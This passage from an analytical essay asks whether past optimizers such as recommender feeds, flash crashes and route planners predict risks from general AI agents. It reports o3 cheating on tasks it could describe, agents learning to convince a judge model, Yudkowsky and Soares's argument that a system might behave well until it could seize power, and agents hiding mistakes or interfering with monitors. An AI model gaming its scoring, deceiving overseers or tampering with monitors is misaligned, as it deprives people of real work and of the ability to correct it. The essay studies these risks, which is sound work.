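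These tasks were chosen because o3 was known to cheat on them, so the results provide little evidence about how often it would cheat elsewhere. But o3 could describe the intended behaviour and still did something else, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. A better understanding might have helped the boat-racing agent of a decade ago, which had no representation of what its designers intended.

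*Hack-Verifiable Environments* found a larger benefit from instructions: telling models to obey the rules reduced cheating in its tests but didn't end it. Understanding is most useful when developers can build it into the target, for example by having another model judge whether a result is what the user wanted. The judge is a better proxy, but the agent may still learn to convince it instead of doing the work, which is a more sophisticated form of writing for the algorithm.

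### When a system can prevail over its overseers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would regard most of this evidence as irrelevant. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the future into "before", when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it could do both and so must never try. Developers can test their methods only in the "before" period, but those methods have to work on the first attempt in the "after" period.

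A passage from the book's online supplement, which a reader quotes in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he could be trusted as dictator of a country. Bob knows the townspeople can still overrule him, so his good behaviour shows only how he acts when abuse would fail. Someone who intended to abuse real power would also have reason to behave well in the town.

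If this is right, feeds are almost worthless as evidence about the most serious danger, that a general agent would seize power once it could. No recommender has ever been in a position to overpower the company that runs it, so what feeds did to their users is about equally likely whether or not a general agent would seize power, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same reasoning weakens reassuring evidence, because the good behavior of today's chatbots, the small effects in experiments on feeds and the quick repair of stock markets also date from before any system could overpower its operators. Anyone who dismisses these findings for that reason can't also count social media as a warning about takeover.

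Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of something like this. The two writers call language models "noisy sources of evidence" when the models behave well, but their supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour by the models as support for their view. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the theory can't be tested. The charge has some force, but it isn't always inconsistent to learn more from bad behaviour than from good. Training would produce friendly answers whether or not the system was going to remain safe, while an agent that breaks rules it can state at least shows that training has not made it follow them. How much more we learn from the bad behaviour depends on how surprising it would be in a system that was going to remain safe.

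Other critics deny that there is a sharp line. The essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls the division "anti empirical" and predicts that accidents will become visible long before any system could destroy the world. Barnett and colleagues cite Microsoft as something that is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through similar intermediate stages. *AI as Normal Technology* also stresses continuity between past and future AI.

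Even with gradual progress, the first system that could win would be in a situation that no earlier system had faced, though it might be only slightly more capable than its predecessor. That alone doesn't show that it would behave differently. One commenter points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The dispute is over whether a real chance of winning is only a change of setting, like that one, or gives the system a reason to act differently.

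The history of social media is evidence about one part of this dispute, how people respond to failures that get steadily larger, though it contains nothing about takeover. The optimists expect people to learn from such failures. Some commenters reply that people already see them and respond with patches, without fixing the cause. Lawfare's review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that the book's thesis leaves open, along with how hard it is to align AI and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

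Many possible harms also require far less capability than the ability to defeat humanity, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's threshold. A much weaker agent could ruin a company's accounts, and evidence from weak systems can be quite informative about that kind of harm.

### Optimizers that caused little trouble

The opposite worry is that feeds and flash crashes are misleading evidence, since people picked them as examples because they went wrong. Software that chooses routes for drivers, filters spam and decides which power stations should run has also optimized measurable targets at enormous scale for years, and few people argue that it has seriously harmed society.

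Suppose 3 of 30 widely used kinds of optimizer have done serious harm. Someone who had heard only of those 3 would conclude that optimizers nearly always cause trouble, although the true rate is 10%. The results of Pan and colleagues are a small warning against the same mistake, because four of the nine rewards they deliberately made wrong did no measurable harm.

The quiet systems have features that general agents may lack. Software that schedules power stations looks for the cheapest way to meet demand, but it can't loosen the limits engineers have set on what each power line can carry. The imaginary grid agent in Marklund and colleagues' example is dangerous because it can change those limits. When a spam filter hides a job offer, the user can find the message and mark it as wanted, which corrects the filter much more directly than a click on a headline corrects a recommender. Drivers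 also notice within the hour when a navigation app's route makes them late.

The record may also seem good partly because nobody has looked hard for problems. Imagine 100 drivers who can take a main road, which always takes 60 minutes, or a short cut, which takes 0.6 minutes for every car that uses it. The short cut is faster as long as anyone is on the main road, so each driver's route planner recommends it. All 100 drivers end up there and take 60 minutes each. If 50 had stayed on the main road, the other 50 would have arrived in 30 minutes, and the average would have been 45. Every route planner worked as intended, but the drivers lost an average of 15 minutes each and would never know it.

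These systems have caused little visible trouble partly because engineers adjusted or withdrew versions that failed, and the public sees the ones that survived. That is a reason to trust the process that produced them, but not a reason to think that a first attempt at a new kind of optimizer would have been equally harmless.

A fair count would therefore compare general agents with the systems they most resemble. A chatbot trained on users' approval resembles optimizers that are scored on people's reactions, while an agent that schedules deliveries within fixed limits is closer to the power software. If 5 of the 30 kinds of optimizer are scored on people's reactions, and the 3 harmful ones are among those 5, the rate of harm in that group is 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a real count. Without one, famous failures can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often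 it causes serious harm.

### What each claim needs in order to carry over

The *wrong-target claim* carries over to any system that can get a high score without doing what people wanted, which already includes many chatbots and agents. The harm should grow with capability if agents gain ways to raise their scores faster than developers improve the scoring, and if people trust them with more important work in the meantime. It should shrink where developers can use a model's understanding of people to build a better target, keep the grading software out of its reach, and check finished work against tests it hasn't seen. Learning to influence what people want also requires a reward that depends on the same people later, and enough gain from changing them to make the attempt worthwhile.

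The *runaway claim* holds only if agents react strongly to one another or respond in the same way to the same event. A shared response is more likely when the agents are copies of a few models. The danger is greatest where agents get their information mainly from other agents and no common authority can pause them. It remains even when each agent serves its owner well, as the route planners show. Agents can learn to collude only if they meet repeatedly, observe the results of one another's choices and give weight to future profit.

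The *slow-repair claim* carries over to general agents when the people who could correct a system don't bear the losses, or when those who do bear them lack the data or authority to act. A company that runs its own model and hears complaints from customers can repair it very quickly. Repair will probably take longer if anyone can download the model, or if harm builds up slowly among people who never chose to use it. If the agent can also hide its mistakes or interfere with its monitors, even a company that wants to repair it may not know that it needs repair.
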